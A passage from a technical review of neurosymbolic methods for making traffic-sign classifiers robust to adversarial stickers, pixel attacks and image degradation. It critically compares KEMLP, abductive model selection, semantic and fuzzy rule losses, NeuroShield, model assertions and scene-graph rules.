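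If the sign in the top row is a real stop sign with a branch across its edge, KEMLP turns a correct label into an error. The 0.27 probability it gives to "stop sign" is still useful, because the car doesn't have to act on the most probable label. "Not a stop sign" is *e* (about 2.7) times as probable as "stop sign", so stopping is the better choice whenever missing a stop sign is more than 2.7 times as bad as stopping needlessly. On most roads, missing one is probably far worse than that. KEMLP picks the most probable label, so an engineer would have to add the step that weighs the two errors.

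### Learning the weights

A program learns the weights from labelled examples by choosing the values that make the correct answers most probable. In the simplest case, a main model that is right 88% of the time gets a weight of about 2, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

Two rates determine an auxiliary model's weight. The truth rate α is the probability that the model gives its informative report when it should, and the false rate ε is the probability that it gives this report when it should not. The informative report is "octagon" for a permissive octagon detector and "no octagon" for a preventive one. Gürel and colleagues show that the best weight is at least

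$$\ln\frac{\alpha\,(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

where α is the model's lowest truth rate on normal and attacked images and ε its highest false rate. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the weight is at least ln 16, or about 2.8. A mediocre detector can thus outweigh a main model that is right 88% of the time, provided it stays equally reliable under attack.

Ordinary training data do not produce such weights, because the main model was 99.4% accurate on unaltered images and the program learned to rely on it almost entirely. To prevent this, the team randomly flipped the main model's report in some training examples, which forced the program to give the detectors more weight. The share of flipped examples reflects how often the engineer expects the main model to be attacked.

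The team also trained permissive detectors with a much larger penalty for falsely reporting an octagon than for missing one, so that a "yes" would be reliable. They trained preventive detectors with a larger penalty for missing an octagon, so that a "no" would be reliable.

The complete system had 19 models and covered 12 of the 43 GTSRB classes, which the team chose partly for their varied appearance. Eight preventive and six permissive models examined the sign's border. Three more permissive models checked for a blank circle or a particular arrow, and another read the digits 20, 50 and 120. GrabCut, a classical program for separating an object from its background, first isolated the sign in each image. The border models then received only the border, and the content models received only the outlines of the symbols.

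Gürel and colleagues acknowledge that extending this to all 43 classes would take much more work. KEMLP's only backup to the main model for telling speed limits apart is the digit reader, and tape like McAfee's could fool both.

### What the theory guarantees

Gürel and colleagues also derive a lower bound on accuracy for a simplified version with *n* permissive and *n* preventive models:

$$A \ge 1 - \exp\bigl(-2n(\alpha-\varepsilon)^2\bigr)$$

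*A* is the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on attacked ones. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the formula guarantees that *A* is at least 0.51 for *n* = 1 and at least 0.97 for *n* = 5.

The bound rests on strong assumptions. All auxiliary models have the same α and ε, with α greater than ε, and an attack changes neither rate. The models' errors are independent given the true label and whether the image is attacked. Stop signs and other signs are equally common, as are normal and attacked images. The main model is always right on normal images and always wrong on attacked ones, so it is right half the time and its weight is zero. The formula therefore describes a vote among only the auxiliary models, which the attack does not affect.

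The proof also contains a counting error. It treats the result as depending on *n* reports, but *n* models of each type make 2*n* reports. The corrected bound is

$$A \ge 1 - \exp\bigl(-n(\alpha-\varepsilon)^2\bigr)$$

which gives 0.30 for *n* = 1 and 0.83 for *n* = 5. In this simple setting one can also calculate the accuracy exactly. If a coin toss decides ties, it is 80% with one model of each type and 98% with five, so the original figures happen to hold. With ten of each type, the accuracy is 99.84%, slightly below the 99.93% that the published formula guarantees. The conclusion that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of models grows survives the correction, but only if the models' errors are independent.

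The theory is little help in judging the system that the team built. Another theorem gives a condition that guarantees KEMLP will beat its main model. If the main model is right on all normal images and 5% of attacked ones, both kinds are equally common, and the detectors have α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the paper's simplified condition requires eleven models of each type. The experiments used only one permissive and one preventive rule per sign. KEMLP can still beat its main model without meeting this condition, but only experiments can show whether it does.

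### KEMLP under attack

In the test of physical attacks, which used 40 images of stop signs, KEMLP raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5%, or from two correct answers to 35. With so few images, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 73% and 96%. The team added stickers from the earlier RP2 attack to the images digitally and did not photograph altered signs on a road. Because every image showed a stop sign, the test doesn't measure how often stickers would make KEMLP misclassify another sign as a stop sign.

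Training the classifier on partly covered signs could work just as well against stickers. One such network recognised 90% of the stickered signs by itself, one image more than KEMLP with an ordinary main model. With this network as its main model, KEMLP reached 100%. But when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255, the network alone was only 28.8% accurate, and KEMLP raised this to 68.0%. The detectors' main advantage was that they helped against several kinds of attack.

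The team tried three pixel attacks on 3,888 test images. In the white-box attack, the attacker knows the main model's parameters and uses them to compute the alteration. In the two black-box attacks, the attacker trains a substitute network that imitates either the main model or the whole of KEMLP, and attacks the substitute instead. Each cell gives the accuracy of the ordinary main model alone, followed by the accuracy of KEMLP.

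| Largest change per pixel | White-box attack on the main model | Substitute for the main model | Substitute for all of KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 67.3% → 85.4% | 85.2% → 91.4% | 81.2% → 89.8% |
| 8/255 | 43.1% → 71.8% | 68.0% → 79.5% | 60.5% → 76.2% |
| 16/255 | 13.5% → 48.9% | 47.6% → 61.2% | 37.6% → 56.1% |
| 32/255 | 3.6% → 26.1% | 25.7% → 41.9% | 24.3% → 37.5% |

The white-box attacks targeted only the main model. Gürel and colleagues could not apply the usual gradient methods to KEMLP as a whole because parts of it, such as GrabCut, are not differentiable and so provide no gradients to follow. The detectors received the altered images, but the attacker had not designed the alterations to fool them. The rise from 43.1% to 71.8% therefore shows that attacks on the main model often fail to transfer to the detectors, but not how KEMLP would perform against an attacker who targeted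 both.

The attack on a substitute for all of KEMLP comes closer to that threat, because the substitute learned from KEMLP's final labels. This attack did more damage than the one on a substitute for the main model, but KEMLP still improved on the main model at every strength. The team takes this as evidence that the gain does not come merely from hiding the gradients. However, the substitute was a single network with the same design as the main model, and the attacker did not use the rules or the separate detectors.

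The same caution applies to comparisons with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, because the attack targeted the whole adversarially trained network but only one of KEMLP's 19 models. Against white-box attacks with changes of up to 8/255, a network trained on changes of that size and KEMLP with an ordinary main model were both 71.8% accurate. On unaltered images, KEMLP was 98.3% accurate and the adversarially trained network was 93.7% accurate. Combining the methods, by giving KEMLP a main model trained on changes of up to 16/255, raised accuracy against the 8/255 attacks to 85.6%.

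With an ordinary main model, KEMLP reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 99.4% to 98.3%, which raised the number of errors on the 3,888 images from about 24 to about 67. The increase is the number of correct predictions that the detectors wrongly overruled, minus the few errors they fixed. If the white-box attack at 8/255 were the only attack, KEMLP would reduce the total number of errors only when more than about 3.7% of images were attacked.

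KEMLP also helps with unintentional image degradation, which is more common on the road than an attack. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 72.4% on images with altered contrast, from 85.5% to 89.6% with altered brightness and from 76.2% to 78.1% in artificial fog.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team tried eleven settings for the share of flipped training examples and reported the best result for each type of test. The best share was 80% for the white-box pixel attacks, 40% for the stickers and 20% for the black-box attacks and image damage. A car has to use one setting without knowing which type of attack or damage it will face. With the share fixed at 50%, the team still found broad improvements across 46 attacks and types of damage.

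*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) offers firmer evidence for a similar design than KEMLP's white-box tests, because its guarantee does not depend on which attack the researchers tried. It computes a certificate, a proof that no alteration up to a given size can change the final answer. On a set of primate photographs, the certified accuracy was over 50% even when the attacker could alter the input to half of the models. The size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, was limited to 0.5.

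A system can also return several labels when the evidence does not settle which one is correct. *COLEP* (2024) does this by applying conformal prediction after its reasoning step. Conformal prediction returns a set that contains the correct label with a probability the engineer chooses, as long as new images resemble those used for calibration. If the set for a sign is {30, 80}, the car can drive at 30 or ask the driver. Taking the lower limit is easier to justify here than in the roadworks example, because some evidence supports each value.

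### Choosing among several complete models

KEMLP has one main model and many simple detectors. In 2025, Leiva and colleagues instead studied several complete models that label the same objects and sometimes disagree. Their method uses abduction, reasoning from observations to the explanation that fits them best. Here, an explanation is a list of which models to trust for which classes.

The researchers trained six detectors on simulated aerial images of a city, one each for rain, snow, fog, dust, falling maple leaves and clear weather. The detectors labelled objects as pedestrians, vehicles, "construction" (buildings) or "nature". For each detector, a program learned error rules of the kind described in the previous section and removed labels that looked wrong. It then checked the remaining labels against one logical rule, that an object cannot belong to two classes. The program looked for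 the set of trusted detector-class pairs that labelled the most objects while keeping the share of contradictions below a limit δ.

Suppose two sign readers pass the same seven signs at night. Reader A, trained in daylight, labels four of them "80" and misses the other three. Reader B labels all seven "30". Accepting every label gives eleven labels and four contradictions, which is too many if δ is 10%. Accepting only B's "30" labels covers all seven signs, whereas accepting only A's "80" labels leaves three unlabelled. The program stops accepting "80" from A but can still accept A's labels for other classes. Choosing the option that covers more signs would be wrong if B reported "30" for everything at night.

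Leiva and colleagues solved this problem in two ways. An integer program finds the exact answer by choosing the best combination of yes-or-no decisions. A faster heuristic goes through the model-class pairs one at a time and keeps whatever adds the most labels without exceeding δ. If an object still has several labels, both methods keep the one from the most confident detector.

On 15 test sets with mixed weather, the exact method improved on the best single detector by a relative average of about 13.6% in F1 score and 16.6% in accuracy. F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one test set and from 0.18 to 0.21 on the hardest, which is still very low. The heuristic did worse than the best single detector on four of the 15 sets.

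The advantage over voting is less certain. The majority vote in that study scored below the average single detector on every test set, which suggests it was a weak form of voting. In their 2026 follow-up, Leiva and colleagues used newer detectors and counted only the votes of models that had detected the object. Voting then did as well as abduction, with an average F1 of about 0.64.

The methods differed more when several models made the same mistake. In a simulated attack, the researchers chose objects at random and made three of the six models report the same wrong class. With 90% of objects affected, the exact method had an average F1 of 0.42 and the vote had 0.35. The simulation changed the models' outputs directly, so it does not show how hard it would be to cause these errors by altering an image.

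Abduction also needs the models to disagree. In a test with one detector for ordinary images and one for infrared, the two rarely contradicted each other, so abduction gave the same result as voting. Its F1 was 0.67, just below the infrared detector's 0.68.

Speed is also an obstacle to using these methods in a car. On a server processor, the heuristic took between 2 and 20 seconds for each test set, or 1.4 to 3 milliseconds per object, while the exact method took more than four minutes. Both methods use a whole collection of images to determine which models to trust. A car would have to rely on the signs it had recently passed, and it might pass only a few before the weather changed.

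The experiments also relied on information that a car does not have. The researchers determined which detections from different models referred to the same object by matching them to the correct boxes in the dataset. In the 2026 study, they also removed every detection that matched no real object. A car would have to do both without the correct boxes, and a matching mistake could make two correct labels contradict each other, for example when one model reads the motorway sign and another reads the exit sign beside it.

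## Using violations to train the network

The abduction method of Leiva and colleagues chooses which detector to trust but leaves the detectors themselves unchanged, so the same mistake can return on the next drive. Engineers can also use rules to change the network, either by adding a penalty for breaking rules to the training objective or by collecting violations that occur in use, correcting the labels and training again. Adding a penalty requires a formula that turns a broken rule into a number, while retraining requires the correct label, which a violation does not supply.

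### Semantic loss

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps that lower a number called the loss. A rule that is either true or false gives these steps no direction, because a tiny change in a probability almost never changes whether the rule is satisfied. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) solved this in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* by using the probability that the rule holds instead.

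Take a network with three yes-or-no outputs, "stop", "30" and "80", and the rule that exactly one of them is true. Suppose the network gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. If the outputs are independent, the three combinations that satisfy the rule have these probabilities:

| Combination | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only "stop" | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Only "30" | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
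| Only "80" | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.014 |

The rule therefore holds with probability 0.572, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.572, or about 0.56. In general, if *S* is the set of combinations that the rule allows,

$$L_{\text{sem}} = -\ln \sum_{z \in S}\; \prod_{i:\,z_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,z_i=0} (1-p_i)$$

Raising the probability of "stop" by 0.01 raises the sum by about 0.003, while raising "30" or "80" by the same amount lowers it by about 0.005. Training therefore raises the probability of "stop" and lowers the other two. The formula does not use the right answer, so the semantic loss would still push the network towards "stop" if the sign really read 80.

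Listing every allowed combination takes too long for complicated rules, so Xu and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit of ANDs and ORs whose alternatives never overlap. They then replace each AND with multiplication and each OR with addition. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, although for some rules the circuit is hard to build.

The method helped most when labels were scarce. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained on 100 labelled images reached 78.5% accuracy, and adding the semantic loss on unlabelled images raised this to 98.4%. When every image was labelled, the loss raised accuracy only from 99.34% to 99.36%, because a network that fits its labels already satisfies the rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a similar result for driving scenes, where Stoian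 and colleagues improved detection by up to 3.95% with 20% of the data labelled.

Every image in GTSRB has a label, and attribute labels taken from a table of classes obey the attribute rules by construction. A network that fits those labels rarely violates the rules on ordinary images, so a rule penalty has little to correct there.

### Fuzzy-logic losses

Fuzzy logic treats each probability as a degree of truth and replaces "and" with arithmetic. If a network gives 0.9 to "red" and 0.7 to "octagon", the product rule gives "red and octagonal" a truth value of 0.63, the minimum (or Gödel) rule gives 0.7, and the Łukasiewicz rule, which adds the values and subtracts 1, gives 0.6. The loss is either one minus the truth value or the negative logarithm of the truth value.

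The choice of formula affects what the network learns. The minimum depends only on the lowest value, so each training step corrects just one output. The product depends on all the values, but one near zero weakens the training signal for the others. Takemura and Inoue (2026) compared these formulas in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* by training networks on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. Accuracy on single digits was 91.7% with the product, 87.5% with the Łukasiewicz rule and 82.9% with the minimum.

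Xu and colleagues object that fuzzy losses depend on a rule's wording. "Red and octagonal and red" means the same as "red and octagonal", but the product falls from 0.63 to 0.57. Semantic loss gives both versions the same value because the same combinations satisfy them. When they wrote "exactly one output is true" in fuzzy logic, one version always had a truth value of 1 and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

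### How NeuroShield penalises a broken rule

NeuroShield, the system by Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues, applies such a penalty to traffic signs. Its class and attribute heads all work from one shared set of image features. A table lists the expected shape, colours, icon type and category of each class. For a rule such as "a stop sign is octagonal", let $p_A$ be the confidence in the class and $p_B$ the confidence in the attribute. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the truth of the rule and the loss are

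$$T = \min\Bigl(1,\ \frac{p_B}{p_A}\Bigr), \qquad L = -\ln T$$

If the network scores "stop" at 0.9 and "octagon" at 0.3, the rule's truth value is 0.33 and the loss is 1.10. Xu and colleagues' formula gives a similar loss of 0.99, because the rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.7.

Training can reduce the loss by raising "octagon" to 0.9 or by lowering "stop" to 0.3. If the sign is a stop sign, lowering "stop" is the wrong correction, and the ordinary classification loss, which compares the output with the true label, has to prevent it.

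Penalising each attribute separately had little effect on robustness in early experiments, so the team combined them into a joint rule loss:

$$T_{\text{joint}} = \min\Bigl(1,\ \frac{\prod_j p_j^{\,w_j}}{p_{\text{class}}}\Bigr), \qquad L_{\text{joint}} = -\ln T_{\text{joint}}$$

Suppose the network gives 0.9 to "stop", 0.8 to "octagon" and 0.9 to "red". With both attributes weighted 1, the joint truth is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. Doubling the weight of "octagon" lowers the truth to 0.64 and raises the loss to 0.45. After each pass through the training data, the program gives more weight to the attributes the network gets wrong most often. The product also penalises outputs that agree. If the class and five attributes all score 0.95 and all weights are 1, the loss is still about 0.2, which pushes the network to be more confident about attributes than about the class.

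NeuroShield has another term that the team calls a semantic loss, but it differs from Xu and colleagues' formula. It compares the network's class probabilities with a target that gives equal probability to every class sharing the true sign's attributes. The paper gives all speed-limit signs as an example of such a group. GTSRB has eight, so the target for a 30 sign is 12.5% for each limit.

If the network gives 93% to "30" and 1% to each of the other seven limits, this term adds a penalty of about 1.96. The penalty is the same if the 93% goes to "80" instead, and zero if every limit gets 12.5%. The term therefore discourages certainty about any number, but it does not penalise reading 30 as 80, which is the kind of confusion McAfee's tape caused. The attribute rules do not separate the limits either, so only the ordinary classification loss does.

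### NeuroShield's accuracy under attack

The team trained each network for ten passes through GTSRB. For the versions with adversarial training, it attacked each batch of images by changing each pixel by up to 8/255. When these versions also used rules, it applied all the losses to both the original and attacked images. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
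|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| FGSM and unaltered images | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
| FGSM with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.68% |
| PGD only | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD and unaltered images | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| PGD with rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.0% |

Adding rules without adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 25.5% to 19.9%, and the paper states that rules alone are not enough. Its main claim is that adding rules to PGD training raised accuracy from 38.65% to 56.0%.

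That comparison is unsound because the network trained only on PGD attacks got just 4.5% of unaltered images right. An attacker with a limit on pixel changes can also change nothing, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot be higher than accuracy on unaltered images. This network's accuracy was eight times higher under attack, which points to a fault in the training or the test. The network may have learned to recognise traces of the attack, since the attack program uses the true label to compute its changes. The paper suggests that strong attacks distorted what the network learned about unaltered images, but this doesn't explain well why accuracy on those images was still only 7.0% when training included them.

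Adversarial training normally produces a usable sign classifier. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a similar network with standard adversarial training on GTSRB was 92.16% accurate on unaltered images and 70.77% accurate under PGD. A variant called TRADES reached 94.3% and 74.01%. The adversarially trained network that Gürel and colleagues compared with KEMLP was 93.7% accurate on unaltered images. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports almost the same accuracy on traffic signs with adversarial training (98.72%) as without it (98.69%).

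The 70.77% shows that NeuroShield needs a working baseline before anyone can credit the rules with a gain of 17 points. It does not prove that ordinary adversarial training beats NeuroShield, because attack settings vary between papers.

The FGSM rows are a better test because that baseline works on unaltered images. Adding the rules raised accuracy under PGD by about 8.6 points, from 34.1% to 42.68%. Some of that gain may come from the attribute heads, since learning to predict shapes and colours could make the shared features more robust even without a rule penalty. The paper's comparison does not include a network with the heads but no rule loss, which would be needed to test this.

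### The 2024 ITSC study

The 2024 study by Chaghazardi and colleagues, presented at the intelligent-transport conference ITSC, isolates the effect of the rule penalty better. Its baseline also predicts class, shape and colour, and differs from the rule-trained versions only in lacking the penalty. To calculate the penalty, the program scores how well the network's output satisfies each class's rule and subtracts the highest score from 1. In the earlier "no passing" example, the penalty is about 0.5 with the product and 0.3 with the minimum.

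Averaged over ten training runs, the minimum did best on attacked stop signs, followed by the product and then the baseline. In Takemura and Inoue's experiment with digits, the product did better than the minimum. This may be because their network had to learn what each digit was from the rule, whereas here every image already had labels for class, shape and colour.

The study provides evidence that the rule penalty itself helps, but the study is small and reports its results only in charts. The attacks also came from earlier work, so they were not designed to fool this network's attribute outputs.

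A drawback of taking the highest value is that wrong answers get a low penalty if they agree with each other. Suppose stickers make the network report a stop sign as "no passing", "circle" and "red", each at 0.95. Combining these values with the minimum gives a penalty of only 0.05, because the three answers satisfy the "no passing" rule. Only the losses based on true labels reward correct answers.

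### Retraining on collected violations

A car fleet records far more images than people can label, and violations help engineers choose which images to examine. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote programs of at most 60 lines that flag suspicious outputs. One flags a vehicle that vanishes from a video and reappears moments later, and another flags a disagreement between lidar and a camera. The team inspected 50 flagged cases for each program and found that the model had made an error in 88% to 100% of them, depending on the program. Some of the errors had higher confidence than about 94% of all the model's detections, so a search for uncertain outputs would have missed them.

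When several programs flag errors, people have to decide which images to label first. The team's selection method starts with a random sample from each program's flagged images. After each round of training, it favours the programs whose alarm counts fell most, while keeping a quarter of the labelling budget for random choices among all the programs. On street video, the method reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing images at random or by uncertainty.

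The team also retrained models without human labels. If an object briefly changes class, the program proposes its most common class as the label. If an object vanishes for a frame, the program fills in its box from neighbouring frames. For the driving data, the program uses lidar detections to supply boxes that the camera model missed.

| Task | Before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in street video (detection score) | 34.4 | 49.9 |
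| Vehicles in driving images (detection score) | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Heart rhythms (accuracy) | 70.7% | 72.1% |

Improving the video model took only 1,000 extra frames, 750 of which had triggered an alarm. The gains are real because the team measured them against correct labels rather than by counting alarms.

The same approach could work for a sign reader that briefly confuses two limits. If five frames give 30, 30, 80, 30 and 30, the most common reading is probably right, and the odd frame becomes a useful training example. But if the network makes the same mistake in four of the five frames, the most common reading is wrong, and retraining on it makes the error more likely. Labels from an independent source, such as a person or a reliable map, are safer for images that the network may misread most of the time.

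### Abductive learning

In abductive learning, a reasoner revises the network's labels. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes this process as a loop. The network labels each image, and the reasoner checks whether those labels and the rules together imply an outcome that is already known. If they do not, the reasoner changes some labels until they do, and the network trains on the changed labels as if they were correct. The loop repeats until the network stops changing.

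Suppose a road authority's records show that one of four signs on a route reads 80 and the others read 30, but not which one reads 80. The network reads them as 30, 80, 80 and 30. Changing either 80 to 30 makes the readings match the records. If the reasoner changes the wrong one, the network trains on a 30 labelled "80" and an 80 labelled "30", and it will probably be more confident in both mistakes in the next round.

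Checking many possible corrections also takes time. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025) reduced the number of rule queries to five, while earlier methods allowed hundreds or more. Fewer queries make the loop faster but do not determine which of several valid corrections is true.

In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) measured how often the loop settles on wrong labels. They used photographs of cats and birds and told the program only how many cats were in each group of four. With 24 photographs in six groups, 9,216 labellings matched all the counts. All 96 training runs found a labelling that matched, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph.

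Gao and Jiang also proved that training can reach a point after which the network's labels no longer change, whether they are right or wrong. This happens once the probability that the labels satisfy all the rules at once exceeds one half. That probability is the sum inside Xu and colleagues' semantic loss, so the threshold corresponds to a semantic loss of about 0.69. To change a label, the network would have to pass through a state in which both options are equally likely, and in that state the probability is at most one half. The proof assumes fixed image features, sufficiently small training steps, and rules under which any two valid labellings differ in at least two places. In the experiments, Gao and Jiang changed the training procedure in three ways after each run had passed this point, and all 288 continuations kept every label.

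A similar problem appeared when the researchers trained the whole network on 1,024 photographs. They did the training in pairs of runs that started from the same network, using two common algorithms, SGD and Adam. In the 28 pairs where both runs matched every count, a median of 90 labels differed between the two runs. Each extra percentage point of mislabelled training photographs lowered accuracy on new photographs by about one point. Engineers could use these differences to choose images for people to label, preferably early in training, before the wrong labels become fixed.

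### Reasoning shortcuts

These wrong labellings are reasoning shortcuts, because they satisfy the rules with the wrong meanings. Suppose a network learns without labels from the rules that stop signs are octagonal and speed-limit signs are round.

| Actual sign | Intended output | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | "stop", "octagon" | "speed limit", "circle" |
| Speed-limit sign | "speed limit", "circle" | "stop", "octagon" |

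In the shortcut, class and shape always agree with each other, but both are always wrong. Both columns fully satisfy the rules, so a rule loss cannot distinguish between them.

Class labels would rule out this swap, but they would not prevent a shape network from recognising the word STOP instead of the outline, as in the earlier case. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* argues that many tasks do not contain enough information for a model to learn the correct concepts.

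One remedy is to add rules, which Takemura and Inoue tested with pairs of digit images and four known sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. A network can satisfy all four while reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3+2=5 and 3+3=6. Adding 0+2=2 determines the meaning of 2, and therefore of 3 and 4. The table compares semantic loss with Takemura and Inoue's method, which encodes the rules as a matrix, and NeurASP, which uses a logic solver to list the valid answers.

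| Method | Four rules | With 0+2=2 | With 0+2=2, 0+3=3 and 0+4=4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |

With the fifth rule, only the correct reading of the five digits satisfies all the rules, but training with semantic loss still failed to find it. Good rules are therefore not enough if the training method cannot escape an early mistake. Gao and Jiang saw the same problem when they gave a program counts for pairs of photographs. Together, the counts could be satisfied only by the correct labels, but most pairs contained one cat and one bird, so their counts stayed the same if the two labels were swapped. When these ambiguous pairs had 98% of the weight in training, 25 of 96 runs ended with every label reversed, compared with none at 90%.

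Ideally, engineers would test a rule set for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this test as a search for another assignment of meanings that satisfies every rule. It proves that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every rule set. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. A program can still check every possibility for a small rule set, such as the two sign rules above.

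Direct attribute labels, which NeuroShield and the ITSC study both use, are a stronger remedy because they specify what each output should mean. For signs, however, the network can still use the STOP shortcut if the labels are copied from a class table.

### Why a trained rule makes a weaker check

Training a network on a rule teaches it to avoid violations, but it can do this without learning the correct answer. Takemura and Inoue showed this with digits. They removed every label for the digit 6 and gave the network a rule: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network trained with semantic loss learned never to report 9 for the upside-down sixes, but it recognised none of the sixes. If the rule were later used as a check, it would never apply to these images, because the "if" condition would always be false.

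The stop-sign rule has the same weakness, because a network can satisfy "every stop sign is octagonal" by never reporting a stop sign. Training on labeled stop signs makes this less likely on ordinary images, but it helps less on unfamiliar ones.

The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the sixes, so the failure is avoidable, but it recognised only 42.4% of those in another set of handwritten digits. NeurASP, which did so well with the sums, recognised none of the sixes in either set.

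Xu and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how much less useful a rule becomes as a check after a network is trained on it. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a grid, and the rule required its output to form a valid path. In another, it had to predict how people would rank four types of sushi, and the rule required a valid ranking. Every fully correct answer satisfies the rule, so the published accuracies are enough to calculate what share of the wrong answers violated it.

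| Task and training | Answers satisfying the rule | Fully correct answers | Wrong answers the rule would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, ordinary training | 7.0% | 5.6% | 98.5% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 42.1% |
| Rankings, ordinary training | 2.7% | 1.0% | 98.3% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 51.8% |

Training with the rule made the path network right five times as often, but the share of all answers that satisfied the rule and were still wrong rose from 1.4% to 41.4%. Among paths that satisfied the rule, the proportion that were correct fell from four in five to two in five.

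In a sign reader, the rule check could lose more of its ability to catch errors if the class and attribute outputs share layers, as in NeuroShield. NeuroShield's joint loss function trains these outputs to agree on both ordinary and attacked images. If an attack still fools the network, the attributes may now agree with the wrong class, where before this training they would have contradicted it. NeuroShield's published accuracies do not show whether this happens, because they do not separate wrong labels that broke a rule from wrong labels that satisfied every rule.

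Engineers can measure the effect on labelled test images by comparing the share of wrong readings that violate each rule before and after training. They can also keep some evidence out of training. For example, they could train the network with shape and colour rules, and then check its readings with a separately trained shape detector and a rule about which limits the law allows on each road.

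## Checking a reading against other objects, earlier frames, sensors and maps

A 30 sign and an 80 sign have the same shape and colours, so rules about those features cannot catch a confusion between them. A check can also use nearby objects, earlier video frames, another sensor or a map. Earlier frames and maps can help check the number itself. Nearby objects and other sensors are more useful when the network has read the number correctly but the sign applies to a different road, or when the object is not a sign at all.

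### Rules about neighbouring objects

A scene graph lists the objects in an image and the relations between them, such as "train on tracks". Yang, Kerce and Fekri, in *LOGICDEF* (2022), use these graphs to correct labels that an attacker has changed. In their example, a patch added digitally to the image makes a classifier label a train "cat". The object still has a door and stands on tracks, so a rule can identify it:

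$$\text{has}(x,y) \wedge \text{door}(y) \wedge \text{on}(x,z) \wedge \text{tracks}(z) \rightarrow \text{train}(x)$$

A program finds such rules by searching the graphs of training images for relations that lead from an object to a characteristic neighbour. It gives each rule a confidence λ, the share of objects satisfying the rule that really belong to the class. "Has an engine" identifies an airplane with a confidence of 0.94. The system then combines the rules with the classifier's probability $f_c$ for each class *c*:

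$$P(c) \propto f_c \,\exp\Bigl(\pi \sum_{j} \lambda_j R_j(x)\Bigr)$$

The sum covers the rules for class *c*, and $R_j(x)$ is 1 if the object satisfies rule *j* and 0 if not. Yang and colleagues set the strength π to 20, so one satisfied rule with a confidence of 0.9 multiplies a class's score by $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, which would outweigh almost any classifier's prediction. To limit the damage from bad rules, the system considers only the 15 classes whose training images most resemble the object in the classifier's internal representation. This makes a bird with a tail and wings less likely to be classified as a plane.

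The team tested the system on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with scene graphs made by people. The attack placed a patch over up to 20% of one object's region. The rules in the table are those the program found plus 297 from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts.

| Condition | Accuracy, all 150 classes | Accuracy, signs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, classifier alone | 36.1% | 72.1% |
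| Attack, classifier with adversarial training | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Attack, rules with relations from a network | 31.6% | 71.1% |
| Attack, rules with relations from annotators | 34.9% | 71.4% |

The paper emphasises that the last row reaches 97% of the accuracy without an attack. A car has no annotators to label relations, so the 88% in the row above is more relevant. Both percentages compare an attacked system with rules to an unattacked classifier without them. Attacked buildings with rules and annotated relations scored 80.4%, while untouched buildings without rules scored 63.9%, so the rules evidently help with ordinary errors too. The experiment also gave the system the correct box around every object, and the attacker did not try to corrupt the graph.

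The result for signs is impressive, but all signs belong to a single class in this test. A rule that signs hang on poles would distinguish a sign from a cat, but not a speed limit of 30 from one of 80.

### Common-sense rules for a street

Adilova, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, apply similar rules to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. They use probabilistic soft logic, where statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and each rule has a weight. One rule holds that an object on a pavement near a traffic light is a pedestrian. If "on a pavement" has a truth of 0.9 and "near a traffic light" 0.8, the Łukasiewicz formula gives the combination 0.7. If the program then gives "pedestrian" only 0.4, the rule falls short by 0.3. The penalty is the weight times the square of the shortfall:

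$$0.246 \times 0.3^2 \approx 0.022$$

The program searches for the truth values with the lowest total penalty, given that the values for the three possible classes (pedestrian, traffic sign and traffic light) must add up to 1.

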